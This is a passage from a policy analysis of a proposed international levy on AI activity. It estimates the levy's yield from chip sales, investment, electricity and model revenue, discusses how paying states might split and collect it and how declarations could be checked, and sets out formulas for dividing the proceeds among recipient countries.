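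Electricity is a much smaller base. Epoch AI estimates that AI chips needed more than 10 gigawatts in January, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. That estimate uses the chips' rated maximum power, and Epoch AI estimates that a whole site draws roughly twice as much power as its chips. Drawing 20 gigawatts all year would use about 175 million megawatt-hours, worth $14 billion at an assumed price of $80 per megawatt-hour. The true figure could be lower because the chips do not all run at full power, or higher because companies have installed many more since January.

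Model developers earn far less than their suppliers. OpenAI's revenue rose nearly 50% to $10 billion in the third quarter, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*, and by the end of November it was earning at a pace of about $50 billion a year. Anthropic's revenue was $11.6 billion in the second quarter, or about $46 billion a year at that pace, according to the share-sale prospectus cited in Tully's *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (2026). At these rates, the two companies together earn about $96 billion a year, about a quarter of the $400 billion in the earlier royalty example.

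Most of the visible profit is still in chips. Nvidia's operating profit over the same four quarters was $239 billion, almost three times the $81.5 billion it made in the financial year ending in January 2025. Operating profit is a better guide than net income, which in the April quarter included $15.9 billion in gains on shares Nvidia held in other companies.

Anthropic reported an adjusted operating profit of $1.62 billion for the first half of 2026. This excludes staff shares and a huge change in the value of its convertible notes. With those included, Anthropic lost $80 billion, so its taxable profit could be quite different from either figure. According to GameBusiness.jp's *OpenAI、四半期売上高が初の100億ドル突破、年換算500億ドルに。企業向けAIが牽引* (2026), OpenAI's operating loss grew to about $10.9 billion in the third quarter, which is more than its revenue.

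The table applies a low and a high rate to each base, with 10% evasion and an elasticity of 1 throughout. For profits, the elasticity reflects companies declaring less profit when the rate rises.

| Base | Period | Size | Yield at 1% | Yield at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's data-centre sales | Year to 25 October 2026 | $334bn | $3.0bn | $27.3bn |
| Capital spending by Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft | 2026 plans, as of October | $730bn | $6.5bn | $59.7bn |
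| Electricity for AI data centres | Chips in place in January 2026 | $14bn | $0.1bn | $1.1bn |
| Revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Annual pace, second quarter (Anthropic) and November (OpenAI) | $96bn | $0.9bn | $7.9bn |
| Nvidia's operating profit | Year to 25 October 2026 | $239bn | $2.1bn | $19.6bn |

All five rows leave companies out. The chip and profit rows cover one company, and the investment row omits all of China and specialist cloud firms such as CoreWeave.

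### Counting the same dollar twice

The five bases add up to $1.4 trillion, but that total is meaningless because it includes much of the money more than once. When Microsoft buys a $40,000 chip from Nvidia, Nvidia records a sale and Microsoft records an investment, which adds $80,000 to the total. A 5% levy on both would take $4,000, or 10% of the chip's price.

Adding the chip and investment rows gives $1,064 billion, but this counts up to $240 billion of spending twice. Of Nvidia's $107.6 billion in data-centre sales last quarter, $60.1 billion came from "hyperscale" customers, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). Nvidia uses that term for public clouds and the largest consumer internet companies, a group that includes the four in the investment row. At that pace, the group spends about $240 billion a year with Nvidia. Subtracting that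 amount leaves a base of roughly $820 billion.

Revenue from models overlaps with the other rows too. Anthropic spent $5.6 billion of its $11.6 billion in second-quarter revenue on computing, and its cloud suppliers use such payments to recover the cost of their chips. Nvidia's profit is the part of its sales left after costs, which last quarter was $77.5 billion of $115.8 billion in total revenue.

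A government may still charge at two points, for instance to catch companies that avoid one of them. The estimate should then apply the combined rate to whatever both levies cover, and allow for a larger fall in demand. If a treaty taxes chips when they are sold, the simplest way to avoid taxing them twice is to deduct their price from the investment that a second levy covers.

### Compared with aid and the UN's plans

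The OECD put official development aid from its main group of donors at about $212 billion in 2024, and forecast a fall of 9–17% in 2025, to roughly $176–193 billion. The $21.4 billion in the worked case is about an eighth or a ninth of the 2025 forecast, and slightly more than a 9% cut would remove. So a 5% levy on $500 billion, with all the proceeds sent abroad, might do little more than reverse one year's reduction in aid. Paying $100 a person would take $600 billion, more than three times the aid forecast for 2025.

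The comparison also shows how easily a government could offset the transfer by cutting aid. If a frontier state paid $5 billion into the pool and cut its aid by the same amount, recipient states as a group would gain nothing. Climate Policy Initiative says levy revenue should come on top of existing commitments and governments should report it on a separate line.

The United Nations has named much smaller sums for AI. A 2025 report by the Secretary-General suggested an initial $1–3 billion for a Global Fund for AI, according to Digital Watch's *UN Secretary-General report outlines voluntary financing options for AI capacity building*. Over two to four years, the money would help countries with almost no AI capacity acquire basic skills, computing, data and models, and help some others reach the next stage. A 1% levy on Nvidia's data-centre sales would raise the full $3 billion in one year.

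The report proposed only voluntary payments. Under one option, large technology platforms would donate 0.01–0.05% of "relevant technology transactions". On $500 billion of transactions, this would raise $50–250 million a year, so even at the top rate it would take four years to reach $1 billion. A very low compulsory rate could therefore fund capacity building, but no plausible rate on today's industry could fund a cash dividend large enough for people to notice.

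### If the boom continues or ends

All these bases could change a lot before a treaty takes effect. Nvidia expects about $130 billion in revenue this quarter, and it has raised its growth forecast for the following financial year to about 75%, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Raises Fiscal 2028 Growth Outlook to 75% as AI Demand Holds* (2026). If it meets both forecasts and data centres keep their 93% share of sales, it will sell about $690 billion of data-centre equipment in the year to January 2028, twice as much as in the past four quarters.

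This quarter has an extra week, so Nvidia's forecast implies that revenue per week would rise by only about 4%. Revenue could exceed the forecast, which assumes no sales of data-centre processors to China. Nvidia also beat its forecast for the quarter to July, taking in $96.2 billion rather than the predicted $91.0 billion.

The customers who ultimately pay for the chips also show signs of weakness. OpenAI's annualized revenue had stayed at about $50 billion for two months by the end of November, and its quarterly performance was nearly 20% below plan, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). Dina (2026), in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*, cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that the company is still far from profitable.

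The next table shows what a 5% levy would raise from chip sales if they doubled or halved, and from AI income in an economy that AI has transformed. The last row assumes that AI income is 20% of a world output of $120 trillion.

| Scenario | Base | Yield at 5% | Per person, for 6 billion people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's data-centre sales, past four quarters | $334bn | $14.3bn | $2.40 |
| Investment falls and sales halve | $167bn | $7.2bn | $1.20 |
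| Boom continues to January 2028 | $690bn | $29.6bn | $4.90 |
| AI takes a fifth of world income | $24,000bn | $1,030bn | $171 |

The boom alone adds only $2.50 a person. For the dividend to reach $100, a $500 billion base would have to grow by 75% a year for about six years, by which time AI would be a major part of the world economy. Recipient states are therefore bargaining mostly over revenue from an economic transformation that may never happen. If it did, a fixed sum based on this year's sales would be worth very little to them, while a percentage would grow with the industry.

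A slump in hardware purchases would reduce revenue from a levy on chip sales faster than revenue from an annual levy on the original price of installed hardware. If companies had been buying the same amount of hardware every year and using it for four years, halving their purchases would immediately halve the yield of the sales levy. The annual levy would raise only an eighth less in the first year, because three-quarters of the installed hardware would date from before the slump.

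Receipts from profit taxes would fall fastest. If Nvidia's quarterly revenue halved while its gross margin stayed at 74.8% and its operating expenses at $9.2 billion, its operating profit would drop from $77.5 billion to about $34 billion, a fall of 56%. If its gross margin also fell to 60%, operating profit would drop by 67%. Nvidia expects its margin to fall to 71–72% this quarter.

Long contracts partly protect the tax base. Tully reports that Anthropic has signed computing deals worth $630 billion, of which 70% are non-cancellable, so it owes the money whether or not it uses the capacity. Cloud companies can rely on that income only as long as Anthropic can pay. If several developers ran short of money at once, the tax base would shrink despite the contracts.

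### How productive AI must be to fund a large transfer

Nayebi (2026), in *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?*, approaches the question from the other end. The paper fixes the size of a transfer and calculates how productive AI must become before a government can pay for it. The transfer is 11% of GDP, enough to give each American adult $12,000 a year. The budget balances when

*b* = *Θ* × (1 − *c*) × *R*

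where *b* is the transfer as a share of GDP, *R* is the income from automated capital (machines, software and AI) as a share of GDP, *c* is the fraction of that income lost to operating and compliance costs, and *Θ* is the fraction of the rest that the public captures through taxes or ownership.

The income *R* depends on *γ*, which measures how productive AI is, relative to pre-AI automation, at tasks machines can do. Nayebi holds the set of these tasks fixed and assumes that AI creates no new jobs, so the exercise is a stress test rather than a forecast. The remaining human tasks limit how much the economy gains from better machines because they are hard to replace.

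| Input | Value for the United States |
|---|---|
| Transfer | 11% of GDP |
| Public capture | 14.5%, the effective federal corporate tax rate |
| Operating and compliance costs | 60% of AI income |
| Tasks that can be automated | 42% |
| Elasticity of substitution between tasks | 0.66 |
| Saving, productivity growth, depreciation | 22%, 1.1% and 5.6% a year |

With these inputs, AI must become 5.6 times as productive as earlier automation. If public capture rises to a third, the threshold drops to 3.2 times. For a smaller transfer of 5% of GDP, the threshold is 3.3 times at the original capture rate and 1.9 times at a third. Nayebi concludes that moving from low to moderate capture can substitute for a great deal of technical progress, and that raising capture further, up to full nationalisation, helps less.

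The 5.6 cannot be right, because it violates the model's own budget constraint. Funding 11% of GDP with 14.5% capture and 60% costs requires *R* to be 0.11 / (0.145 × 0.40), or 1.9 times GDP, but no kind of income can exceed total income. Capital's share already reaches 100% when *γ* is about 3.6. Even if AI's owners received all American income, the government could fund a transfer of only 5.8% of GDP at the current capture rate.

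An 11% transfer needs capture of at least 27.5%, however good AI becomes. The paper's thresholds of 5.0 for Singapore's tax rate, 4.4 for Sweden's and 4.2 for Norway's are therefore also impossible. Japan's rate of 29.7% just passes, with a threshold of 3.5. The result for one-third capture is possible but extreme, since automated capital would have to take 83% of all income. The error strengthens Nayebi's main point that below a certain level of capture, waiting for better AI does not help.

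At today's 14.5% capture, the transfer becomes possible if costs fall below about 24% of AI income. Anthropic's computing costs alone were 48% of its revenue in the second quarter. A more basic weakness is that *R* is already about 14% of GDP when *γ* is 1, before AI has added anything. Governments already tax that income and spend the money, so the model overstates what would be available for a new transfer.

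Nayebi also finds that concentrated markets lower the threshold, because a few dominant companies earn more profit for the state to capture. An effect in this direction is plausible, but the estimated size is implausible because the calculation uses a demand elasticity of 1. At that value, the formula gives a single supplier a profit equal to all of GDP.

For a sharing scheme, the model's largest omission is other countries. It has one government and one economy, and it leaves out companies' efforts to shift profits abroad. Nayebi acknowledges that other countries may have legitimate claims and says that *Θ* should mean what is left after meeting them. If the United States captured a third of AI income and passed a quarter of that to recipient states, it would keep about 25% of AI income, less than the 27.5% it needs for its own transfer. It would have to capture 44% to pay the foreign share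 and still keep a third.

The model doesn't distinguish between local and foreign owners, so it is even less suited to a country that imports its AI. With the same inputs (one-third capture and automated capital earning 83% of GDP), the model gives such a country a transfer of 11% of GDP. If foreigners own 95% of that capital and the government can tax only the local owners, it collects enough for a transfer of 0.55% of GDP. Where GDP is $1,000 a person, that is $5.50 a year instead of $110.

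## Splitting the bill among paying states and collecting it

An estimate of a levy's yield gives the total that the paying states could raise together. They still have to agree on what each of them owes. They could divide the bill by national income, which measures what a state can afford, or by AI activity, which is closer to what it gains from the industry. A formula can also mix the two. If the states together owe *T*, and one of them has a fraction *y* of their joint income and a fraction *c* of their joint compute, it owes

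*T* × (*w* × *y* + (1 − *w*) × *c*)

where *w* is the weight on income, between 0 and 1.

Suppose two states together owe $20 billion, and one of them has 60% of their combined income and 80% of their combined compute. That state owes $12 billion if only income counts, $16 billion if only compute counts, and $14 billion if the two are weighted equally. Its bill rises by $400 million for every 10 percentage points of weight that negotiators shift from income to compute.

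### The United States and China

The United States has about 60% of its joint income with China at market exchange rates, as in the example. Other measures of income and AI activity give different splits. The UN divides its regular budget by an adjusted measure of income, and the UN General Assembly's *Scale of assessments for the apportionment of the expenses* (2024) sets the American share at 22% and the Chinese share at 20.004%. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of the AI compute installed since 2022 is in the United States and about 10% is in China, including chips China makes itself. An older Epoch AI measure, the performance of chip clusters in May 2025, gave the United States about three-quarters and China 15%. The gap in revenue is wider still, with China's six leading AI firms earning about 10% of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn together.

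| How the two states split $20 billion | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| UN scale, 2025–2027 | $10.5bn | $9.5bn |
| AI compute installed since 2022 | $17.6bn | $2.4bn |
| Performance of chip clusters, May 2025 | $16.7bn | $3.3bn |
| AI revenue of leading firms | $18.2bn | $1.8bn |

Weighting the UN scale and compute installed since 2022 equally would charge the United States $14 billion and China $6 billion. The United States would presumably argue for using the UN scale, and China for dividing the bill by revenue.

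Negotiators also have to choose between a fixed total and a fixed rate, which affects how much a state gains by cheating. Suppose one state has 80 units of compute and the other has 20. If they owe a fixed $20 billion between them and the larger state hides 10 units, its share falls from 80% to 78%. It saves about $440 million, which the other state has to pay. If each state instead owes $200 million per unit, hiding 10 units saves the larger state $2 billion, all of it at the recipient states' expense. A fixed total therefore makes cheating less profitable. It also gives the other payer a reason to catch the cheating, and that payer probably has better intelligence than most recipients. But under a fixed total, the recipients gain nothing when the industry grows.

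### Which states count as payers

AI companies often work outside their home countries. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) divides the supply chain into 137 elements and records which countries have a place in each. Swiss companies hold nine positions, but only one of these activities takes place in Switzerland. Vietnamese companies hold one position, while Vietnam's territory hosts four. Liu and Turobov note that neither a company's nationality nor an activity's location is enough to show that a government controls the activity.

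The basis for assigning the levy matters most for states that host foreign data centres. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (2025), a review of 775 data centres outside the United States, found that American operators accounted for 48% of all investment and 56% of investment in AI projects. An American cloud company might, for example, own a data centre in Malaysia and rent its chips to a Chinese developer. Malaysia would owe the levy if it were assigned by location, the United States if by ownership, and China if by use.

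Ownership is probably the best default, because most of the profit goes to the owner's country. Malaysia may still want a levy of its own, so a treaty could let the United States deduct that levy from its own bill. If the rate is 2% on hardware worth $10 billion and Malaysia has already collected $50 million, the United States owes the remaining $150 million. Ownership can be hard to establish, though, and the review could not attribute 36% of the investment to any operator.

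Chip-making states are a harder case. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), yet Taiwan has no leading model developer. If the United States already pays a levy on the full $40,000 price of an Nvidia chip, a Taiwanese levy on TSMC's share of that price would tax the same money twice. A treaty on profits could include Taiwan without this double taxation. But Taiwan is not a UN member, so it has no rate on the UN scale, and China would object to its joining as a state. One way around this is to follow the World Trade Organization, which admitted Taiwan as a "separate customs territory".

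China is a frontier state that still calls itself a developing country. *An international plan for sustainable development* (Fabre, Arezki and colleagues, 2026) proposes replacing that category with a sliding scale of income per person, because UN climate rules still count Singapore and South Korea as developing although both are richer than Greece, which counts as developed. China's income per person is close to the world average, so it would pay almost nothing on balance under that scale. A charge on AI activity would make China a payer whatever its income. Beijing could accept that without giving up its developing-country status, which it kept in 2025 when it said it would seek no new special treatment in WTO negotiations.

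A threshold can exempt states with small AI industries, but a simple cut-off makes the bill jump. Suppose a state owes 5% of all its companies' AI revenue once the total exceeds $10 billion. A state with $9.9 billion owes nothing, while one with $10.1 billion owes $505 million. If the charge applies only to revenue above $10 billion, the second state owes $5 million.

States near the threshold might also move in and out of the scheme every year. To prevent this, a treaty could make a state a payer after two years above $10 billion and release it only after two years below $7 billion. It would also need a rule for developers that move to a state below the threshold, perhaps one that keeps charging the state they left for a few more years.

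### Sending each state a bill

Under a system of assessed contributions, an international body bills each state, which can raise the money however it likes. The UN starts from national income, averaged over three and six years, and adjusts it for foreign debt. It then reduces the income counted for poorer states. If a state's income per person is 50% below the world average, the formula leaves out 80% of that 50%, or 40% of the state's income. No state pays more than 22% of the budget or less than 0.001%, and the least developed countries pay at most 0.01%.

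Some of these rules would suit an AI scheme badly. If a state's income doubled in the latest year, the two averages combined would rise by only about a quarter, so a state with a fast-growing AI industry would underpay for years. A 22% ceiling on each state's share requires at least five payers, but two states have most of the AI base. Charging every UN member would provide enough payers but would also bill the recipients. Kenya, for example, would owe $7.4 million of a $20 billion total at its 0.037% rate.

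The UN's collection record is poor. With less than five weeks of 2025 left, only 145 of 193 members had paid that year's dues in full, according to UN News (2025). Arrears on the regular budget ended the year at a record $1.57 billion. By 30 April 2026, members owed a total of $2.8 billion, including $2.04 billion owed by the United States, according to the United Nations' *Member States Must Pay Assessed Contributions in Full, on Time* (2026).

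A UN rule made the shortage worse by requiring the organization to credit unspent money to members, even if it had underspent because they had not paid. A senior official warned in May that the rule would cost the UN about $1.3 billion in 2027 unless members changed it.

In August the United States planned a payment to the UN, which KSL's *US plans $725 million payment towards its large UN debt* put at $725 million and ABC News' *US plans to pay $850 million of the $5 billion it owes* (2026) put at $850 million. By 30 September it owed $1.31 billion on the regular budget, about $730 million less than in April. It also owed $2.95 billion for peacekeeping, according to Legis1's *US Arrears to the UN Reach $4.26 Billion Amid Funding Cuts* (2026), which summarizes a Congressional Research Service report.

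Much of the peacekeeping debt comes from a disagreement over the formula. The UN charges the United States 26.15% of peacekeeping costs, but in 1994 Congress capped US payments at 25%. A legislature could also cap payments to an AI fund, and the damage would be greater because the fund would rely more on a single state. The United States provides 22% of the UN's regular budget, but it would provide 88% of the income of an AI fund that split its bill between the United States and China by compute.

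### Earmarking a national levy

States can instead agree to collect similar taxes at home and set the money aside for a common fund. France and nine other countries did this in 2006 with a levy on airline tickets for Unitaid, which pays for treatment of HIV, tuberculosis and malaria in poorer countries. At first a passenger leaving France paid €1 for an economy seat within Europe and up to €40 for business class on a long flight. Airlines collected the money with the fare. France's civil aviation authority then transferred it to a dedicated account at the French development agency, according to Climate Policy Initiative. The same organization estimates that a willing government can introduce such a levy in one to two years.

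Earmarking keeps the money out of annual budget negotiations only until the legislature changes the law. France later capped the amount going to development at €210 million a year and kept the rest for other uses. An AI agreement that promised "the proceeds of the levy" would need to rule out such a cap, because it would stop recipients' payments from growing with revenue, which is the reason to prefer a percentage to a fixed sum.

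In the European Union, customs duties on imports from outside the bloc belong to the common budget, but national customs offices collect them. Since 2021 each member has kept 25% to cover its costs, and the European Commission has proposed lowering this to 10%. If states kept 25% of a $10 billion AI levy, the fund would receive $7.5 billion. Collecting the levy from a few large companies would cost far less than the remaining $2.5 billion, so most of that money would be a reward to states for taking part.

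EU members also have to cover duties they negligently fail to collect. In 2022 the EU's highest court ruled that Britain had let importers undervalue Chinese clothes and shoes for years, and Britain paid about £2.3 billion in missing duties and interest. A similar rule would be useful in an AI scheme because it would make lax collection expensive for the state. But the rule relies on a court whose rulings members accept, and the United States and China share no such court.

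Even in the EU, members find it hard to agree on new common revenue. Global Redistribution Advocates' *Breaking the Own Resources Deadlock* (2026) describes six years without meaningful progress, despite a Commission package of five new sources worth about €58 billion a year. Governments want new money, but several of the proposals would just move revenue from national budgets to the common one. An AI levy might meet less resistance because frontier states don't yet collect one, but only if states earmark the revenue for sharing before their own ministries come to rely on it.

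### Charging companies directly

Some international funds receive money that never enters a national budget. The Adaptation Fund, which helps developing countries cope with climate change, took its income from carbon credits under the Kyoto Protocol. A company that cut emissions in a developing country could earn credits and sell them. An international registry issued the credits and automatically put 2% of them into the Fund's account for the Fund to sell. Projects in the least developed countries were exempt.

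No government could hold this money back, but the Fund had no protection against falling credit prices. A credit sold for more than €10 in 2011 and less than €1 by the end of 2012. The Fund has raised a little over $200 million in total from credits. The Paris Agreement's newer carbon market raises the Fund's share to 5%.

This method works because a credit does not exist until the registry issues it. AI has no such registry. The closest equivalent is an export licence for chips, which a national government issues and could refuse to share.

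The international oil pollution funds come closer to what an AI scheme could use. They compensate victims of tanker spills with money from companies that receive more than 150,000 tonnes of oil by sea in a year. Member governments report each company's tonnage, and the funds invoice the companies. If a fund needs £30 million and these companies received 1.5 billion tonnes in total, it charges 2 pence a tonne, and a refinery that received 10 million tonnes pays £200,000.

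Companies have paid nearly all of these invoices. Reporting is less reliable. Some governments are years late with their figures, and the fund can't bill a company that hasn't been reported to it. An AI fund would need to send few invoices, because Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate. But all five are American, so the United States would have to require them to pay.

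### Pooling a share and keeping the rest

Fabre and colleagues propose a "Sustainable Union" of willing states that would adopt common taxes on wealth, carbon, fuel, financial transactions and corporate profits. If every country joined, the taxes would raise about $3.4 trillion a year. Each state would put 1% of its national income into a pool, which would pay an equal amount for every resident of the member states. Governments would keep most of the remaining tax revenue.

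The net transfer depends only on how far a country's income per person is from the average. If a country has *P* people and income per person *i*, and the average for all members is *a*, it receives

1% × *P* × (*a* − *i*)

and pays if the result is negative. The paper's figures imply a world average of about $13,500, so the pool would pay $135 per person. A country with an income of $80,000 per person would put in $800 and get back $135, a net cost of $665. One with an income of $2,500 would put in $25 and gain $110.

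A separate transfer, funded by half the revenue from a tax on fortunes above $100 million, would add to what rich countries pay. The paper estimates that the United States would raise new revenue of about 3.9% of national income, send 1.3% abroad and keep 2.6%. The government would therefore gain revenue by joining, although the country's richest residents would lose money.

States could also set conditions for joining. Europe's contribution, for example, could fall by half if the United States and Japan did not join. If a state failed to apply the minimum tax on multinational profits, the Union would collect part of the missing tax, in proportion to the company's activity in member states. If an American AI company had escaped $1 billion of minimum tax and did 40% of its business in the Union, members would demand $400 million.

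That last rule could matter for AI, because Fabre and colleagues don't expect the United States to join soon. The rest of the plan fits AI less well. It bills states by income, so China, the second AI power, would pay almost nothing. AI revenue is also far too small to fund the plan at 1% of national income, which for the United States is about $300 billion. At 0.05%, the United States would contribute about $15 billion, and each person's share would drop from $135 to under $7.

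A large advantage of basing contributions on income is that a state can't lower what it owes by collecting its AI tax badly or hiding data centres, so nobody has to inspect its AI industry.

### Checking what a state declares

If the bill depends on AI activity, the fund needs evidence beyond the state's own figures. The easiest evidence to start with is company accounts. Listed companies want to show investors high sales and can face lawsuits if they exaggerate, so their reports are a useful check on a low declaration to the fund. Reports from the same five American companies would also cover much of the hardware. They are less useful for deciding who used it because, as Epoch AI notes, most frontier developers don't own the chips they run on.

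Inspectors could make a second count from chip sales, using the Epoch AI database that You, Somala and Edelman (2025) document in *Data on AI Chip Sales*. If chip companies sold 5 million chips and all states together declared 4.2 million, inspectors would have 800,000 to find. Some would be in warehouses or on ships, but smugglers may have taken others. Epoch AI estimated the number smuggled into China in two ways, from reports of chips leaving legal supply chains and from the resale market. The results overlap but are very uncertain. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million Nvidia H100 chips by the end of 2025, with a middle estimate of 660,000, or about a third of China's compute.

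A gap that large would change how the bill is split. If the United States has 88 units of compute and China has 12, China owes $2.4 billion of a $20 billion total. If China declares only 8 units, it owes $1.7 billion and the United States pays the difference. Beijing would also have another reason to leave out smuggled chips, since declaring them would expose the smugglers' routes.

Electricity records can show that a declaration is too low. Suppose an operator declares 20,000 chips that draw 1.4 kilowatts each, which need 28 megawatts, or about 56 with cooling and other equipment. If the site draws 90 megawatts, the operator has to explain the other 34. But the extra power could run ordinary servers, and less efficient chips use more electricity for the same work. Inspectors would also need access to the meters. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its figures for Chinese computing as lower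 bounds because so little information is available.

Trading partners' customs records are harder for one state to falsify, because each shipment should appear in both countries' records. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. With a 5% export levy, the missing $3.2 billion would have cost the fund $160 million. Gaps like this can have innocent causes, such as goods that only pass through a port, so they are better grounds for an inspection than for a bill. Comparing records also won't reveal a shipment that both states leave out.

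Governments may soon be able to check where chips are. A chip can exchange signals with a server at a known location, and the delay limits how far away the chip can be. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) reports that American policymakers increasingly see such methods as a way to detect smuggling. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar) describes export checks that governments could introduce within about a year. Location alone would determine which state pays only if the treaty charged the host state. If it charged the owner's state, inspectors would also need ownership records for the American-owned chips in Malaysia. A charge on use would require rental contracts or the token audits that developers are likely to resist.

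## Writing the formula that divides the money among countries

Once frontier states have paid into the pool, a dividend formula fixes each recipient's share. The simplest useful formula needs only two facts about a country, its population *P* and its income per person *y*. The country's share is

*P* × *y*⁻ᵇ / (the sum of *P* × *y*⁻ᵇ over all recipients)

The exponent *b* sets how strongly the formula favours poorer countries. At *b* = 0, income has no effect and everyone gets the same amount. At *b* = 1, people in a country with half the income get twice as much each.

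Suppose three countries share a pool of $100 billion. A poor country has 200 million people with an income of $1,000 each, a middle-income country has 50 million people at $5,000, and a small country has 5 million people at $10,000. The table shows each country's share and the payment per person.

| *b* | Poor country | Middle-income country | Small country |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78.4%, or $392 | 19.6%, or $392 | 2.0%, or $392 |
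| 0.125 | 81.8%, or $409 | 16.7%, or $334 | 1.5%, or $307 |
| 0.5 | 89.3%, or $447 | 10.0%, or $200 | 0.7%, or $141 |
| 1 | 95.0%, or $475 | 4.75%, or $95 | 0.24%, or $48 |

The payments are high because few people share a large pool. The $21.4 billion a year from the earlier estimate would pay about $4.30 to each of 5 billion people, but changing *b* would affect the shares in the same way.

Raising *b* from 0 to 1 adds only $83 to each payment in the poor country, because most of the people live there, and cuts each payment in the middle-income country by $297. If each country had one vote, a high *b* would lose by two to one.

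A high *b* also makes errors in the income figures change the payments more. If the middle-income country's currency lost half its value, its income in dollars would drop to $2,500, although its people might be little worse off at local prices. At *b* = 1 its payment would rise from $95 to $181 per person, and at *b* = 0.125 from $334 to $359. The World Bank averages exchange rates over three years to smooth out such jumps, but a formula that uses its figures will be slow to adjust when a country really does become poorer.

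A government could cheat by understating national income. At *b* = 1, understating it by 10% would bring the middle-income country $5.25 billion instead of $4.75 billion. But most governments want to show voters and lenders a growing economy, which limits the temptation. They have less reason not to overstate their population, which would increase their payment at any value of *b*. The fund could use the United Nations' population estimates, but these start from national censuses, and the Democratic Republic of the Congo held no census for four decades after 1984.

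### Adding losses and contributions

Negotiators can add a term to the formula by multiplying each country's weight by another number, or by setting aside part of the pool to divide under a different rule. Multiplying is riskier, because a country that scores zero on the new term loses its whole dividend.

A term for job exposure would send more money to countries whose workers do tasks that AI can do. IMF economists estimated in 2024 that AI would affect about 60% of jobs in rich countries, 40% in emerging markets and 26% in low-income countries, which have less office work. Suppose exposure is 26% in the poor country and 40% in the other two. If the formula multiplies population by exposure, with *b* = 0, each person in the poor country gets $351 and each person in the other two gets $541. The exposure term therefore counteracts the income term.

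Exposure is also a forecast, and it counts jobs that AI might improve as well as jobs it might destroy. Researchers often score occupations from descriptions of American jobs, which may not fit what a clerk in Nairobi does. Scores change as models improve, so a treaty would need to name one index and a schedule for updating it.

Lost tax revenue, like lost jobs, would be hard to attribute to AI, even though governments publish their receipts. Suppose the middle-income country, with an economy of $250 billion, collects 15% of its income in tax one year and 14% the next. The receipts would show a shortfall of $2.5 billion, but not how much of it AI had caused. If the fund covered all of it, governments would have a reason to cut taxes and claim the lost revenue from the fund.

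A better measure would fix each country's exposure at a date before the agreement and then track losses worldwide. If a country earned $4 billion in call-centre wages in 2024 and call-centre wages have since fallen by 30% worldwide, the formula assigns it a loss of $1.2 billion, whatever its own government has done. Somebody still has to judge how much of the worldwide fall AI caused, but few recipients could influence that judgment.

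The rules for mining the international seabed provide a precedent. The International Seabed Authority's *Equitable Sharing of Financial and Other Economic Benefits from Deep-Sea Mining* (2022) describes a separate fund for developing countries whose mineral exports lose value because of seabed mining. The fund would cover only the part of the loss that the mining caused. An Economic Planning Commission is supposed to write the test for who qualifies, but governments have yet to set it up. According to the Authority's *Report of the Finance Committee* (2026), governments were still discussing the commission's budget in July. No country has needed the test yet because commercial mining has not started, but an AI fund would need one from the first year.

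Contributions of data are harder to measure than losses, because developers rarely publish which countries their training text came from. Language is a poor substitute for that information, since most people who speak French every day live in Africa, while much of the French text online probably comes from France. Customs officers record minerals, but an unrestricted mineral term in the formula would pay China, a frontier state that produces nearly all the world's gallium, a metal used in some chips. Buyers have also paid for the ore already. If they paid too little, a higher mining royalty would correct that more directly than a share of the AI dividend.

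### Rating governments

The World Bank's International Development Association (IDA), which gives grants and cheap loans to poor countries, has the best-documented formula that rewards good government. For the three years to June 2028, the World Bank sets a country's weight at

rating³ × population × (income per person)^−0.125

The income exponent is so small that halving a country's income raises its weight by only 9%. The rating, which runs from 1 to 6, matters far more. A country rated 4 gets 2.4 times as much per person as an equally poor country rated 3. The country rated 3 would have to be about a thousand times poorer than the other to get the same amount per person.

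If the three countries in the example were all eligible and had ratings of 3, 3.5 and 4, the formula would pay $365 per person in the poor country, $474 in the middle-income country and $649 in the small one. The richest country would get the most per person, even though the formula contains a term meant to favour the poorest.

Public administration, which includes budgeting, tax collection and corruption, makes up 68% of the rating. World Bank staff score it on five criteria, so one more point on one criterion adds 0.136 to the rating. A country rated 3 would then get 14% more money.

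The case for rewarding performance is that well-run governments do more with the money. The World Bank Independent Evaluation Group's *Evaluation of the International Development Association Country Allocation System* (2026) cites a 2000 study by Craig Burnside and David Dollar that found aid raised growth only where economic policies were good. William Easterly and colleagues reported in 2004 that this result disappeared when they added more data, so the 2000 study is weak support for cubing a performance rating.

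How well the term fits also depends on why the money is paid. A donor may reasonably send aid where it will do most good. But if people have a claim to a share of AI revenue, or have lost their jobs to AI, a badly run government is a reason to change how the fund pays them rather than how much. The World Bank has gradually shifted weight towards need by lowering its rating exponent, which was 5 until 2014, then 4, and has been 3 since mid-2017.

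The Bank has also had to add exceptions to the formula. A country in a severe conflict usually has a very low rating, so the formula would give it little when its people need help most. The Bank can instead pay such a country as if it were rated 2.5, up to $400 million over three years. For a country rated 2, this nearly doubles the formula payment.

Recipients can't write their own ratings, but a powerful government can pressure the people who do. In 2021 the World Bank abandoned *Doing Business*, its ranking of business regulations, after investigators found that staff had changed data in ways that improved China's position. Staff may also have their own reasons to distort a score. Formulas like IDA's include a mark for how well a country's existing projects are going, which IDA weights at only 8%. This mark can discourage officials from reporting a project in trouble. The GEF Independent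 Evaluation Office, which evaluates an environmental fund with a similar formula, found in 2014 that most organisations with such formulas had changed the mark or were considering doing so, partly to remove that incentive.

Recipients of an AI fund might also distrust their ratings if frontier states controlled them. The United States is the World Bank's largest shareholder. A country that criticised American AI companies might suspect that the fund had lowered its rating in response, and the fund would find it hard to prove otherwise.

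### Avoiding a sudden cut-off

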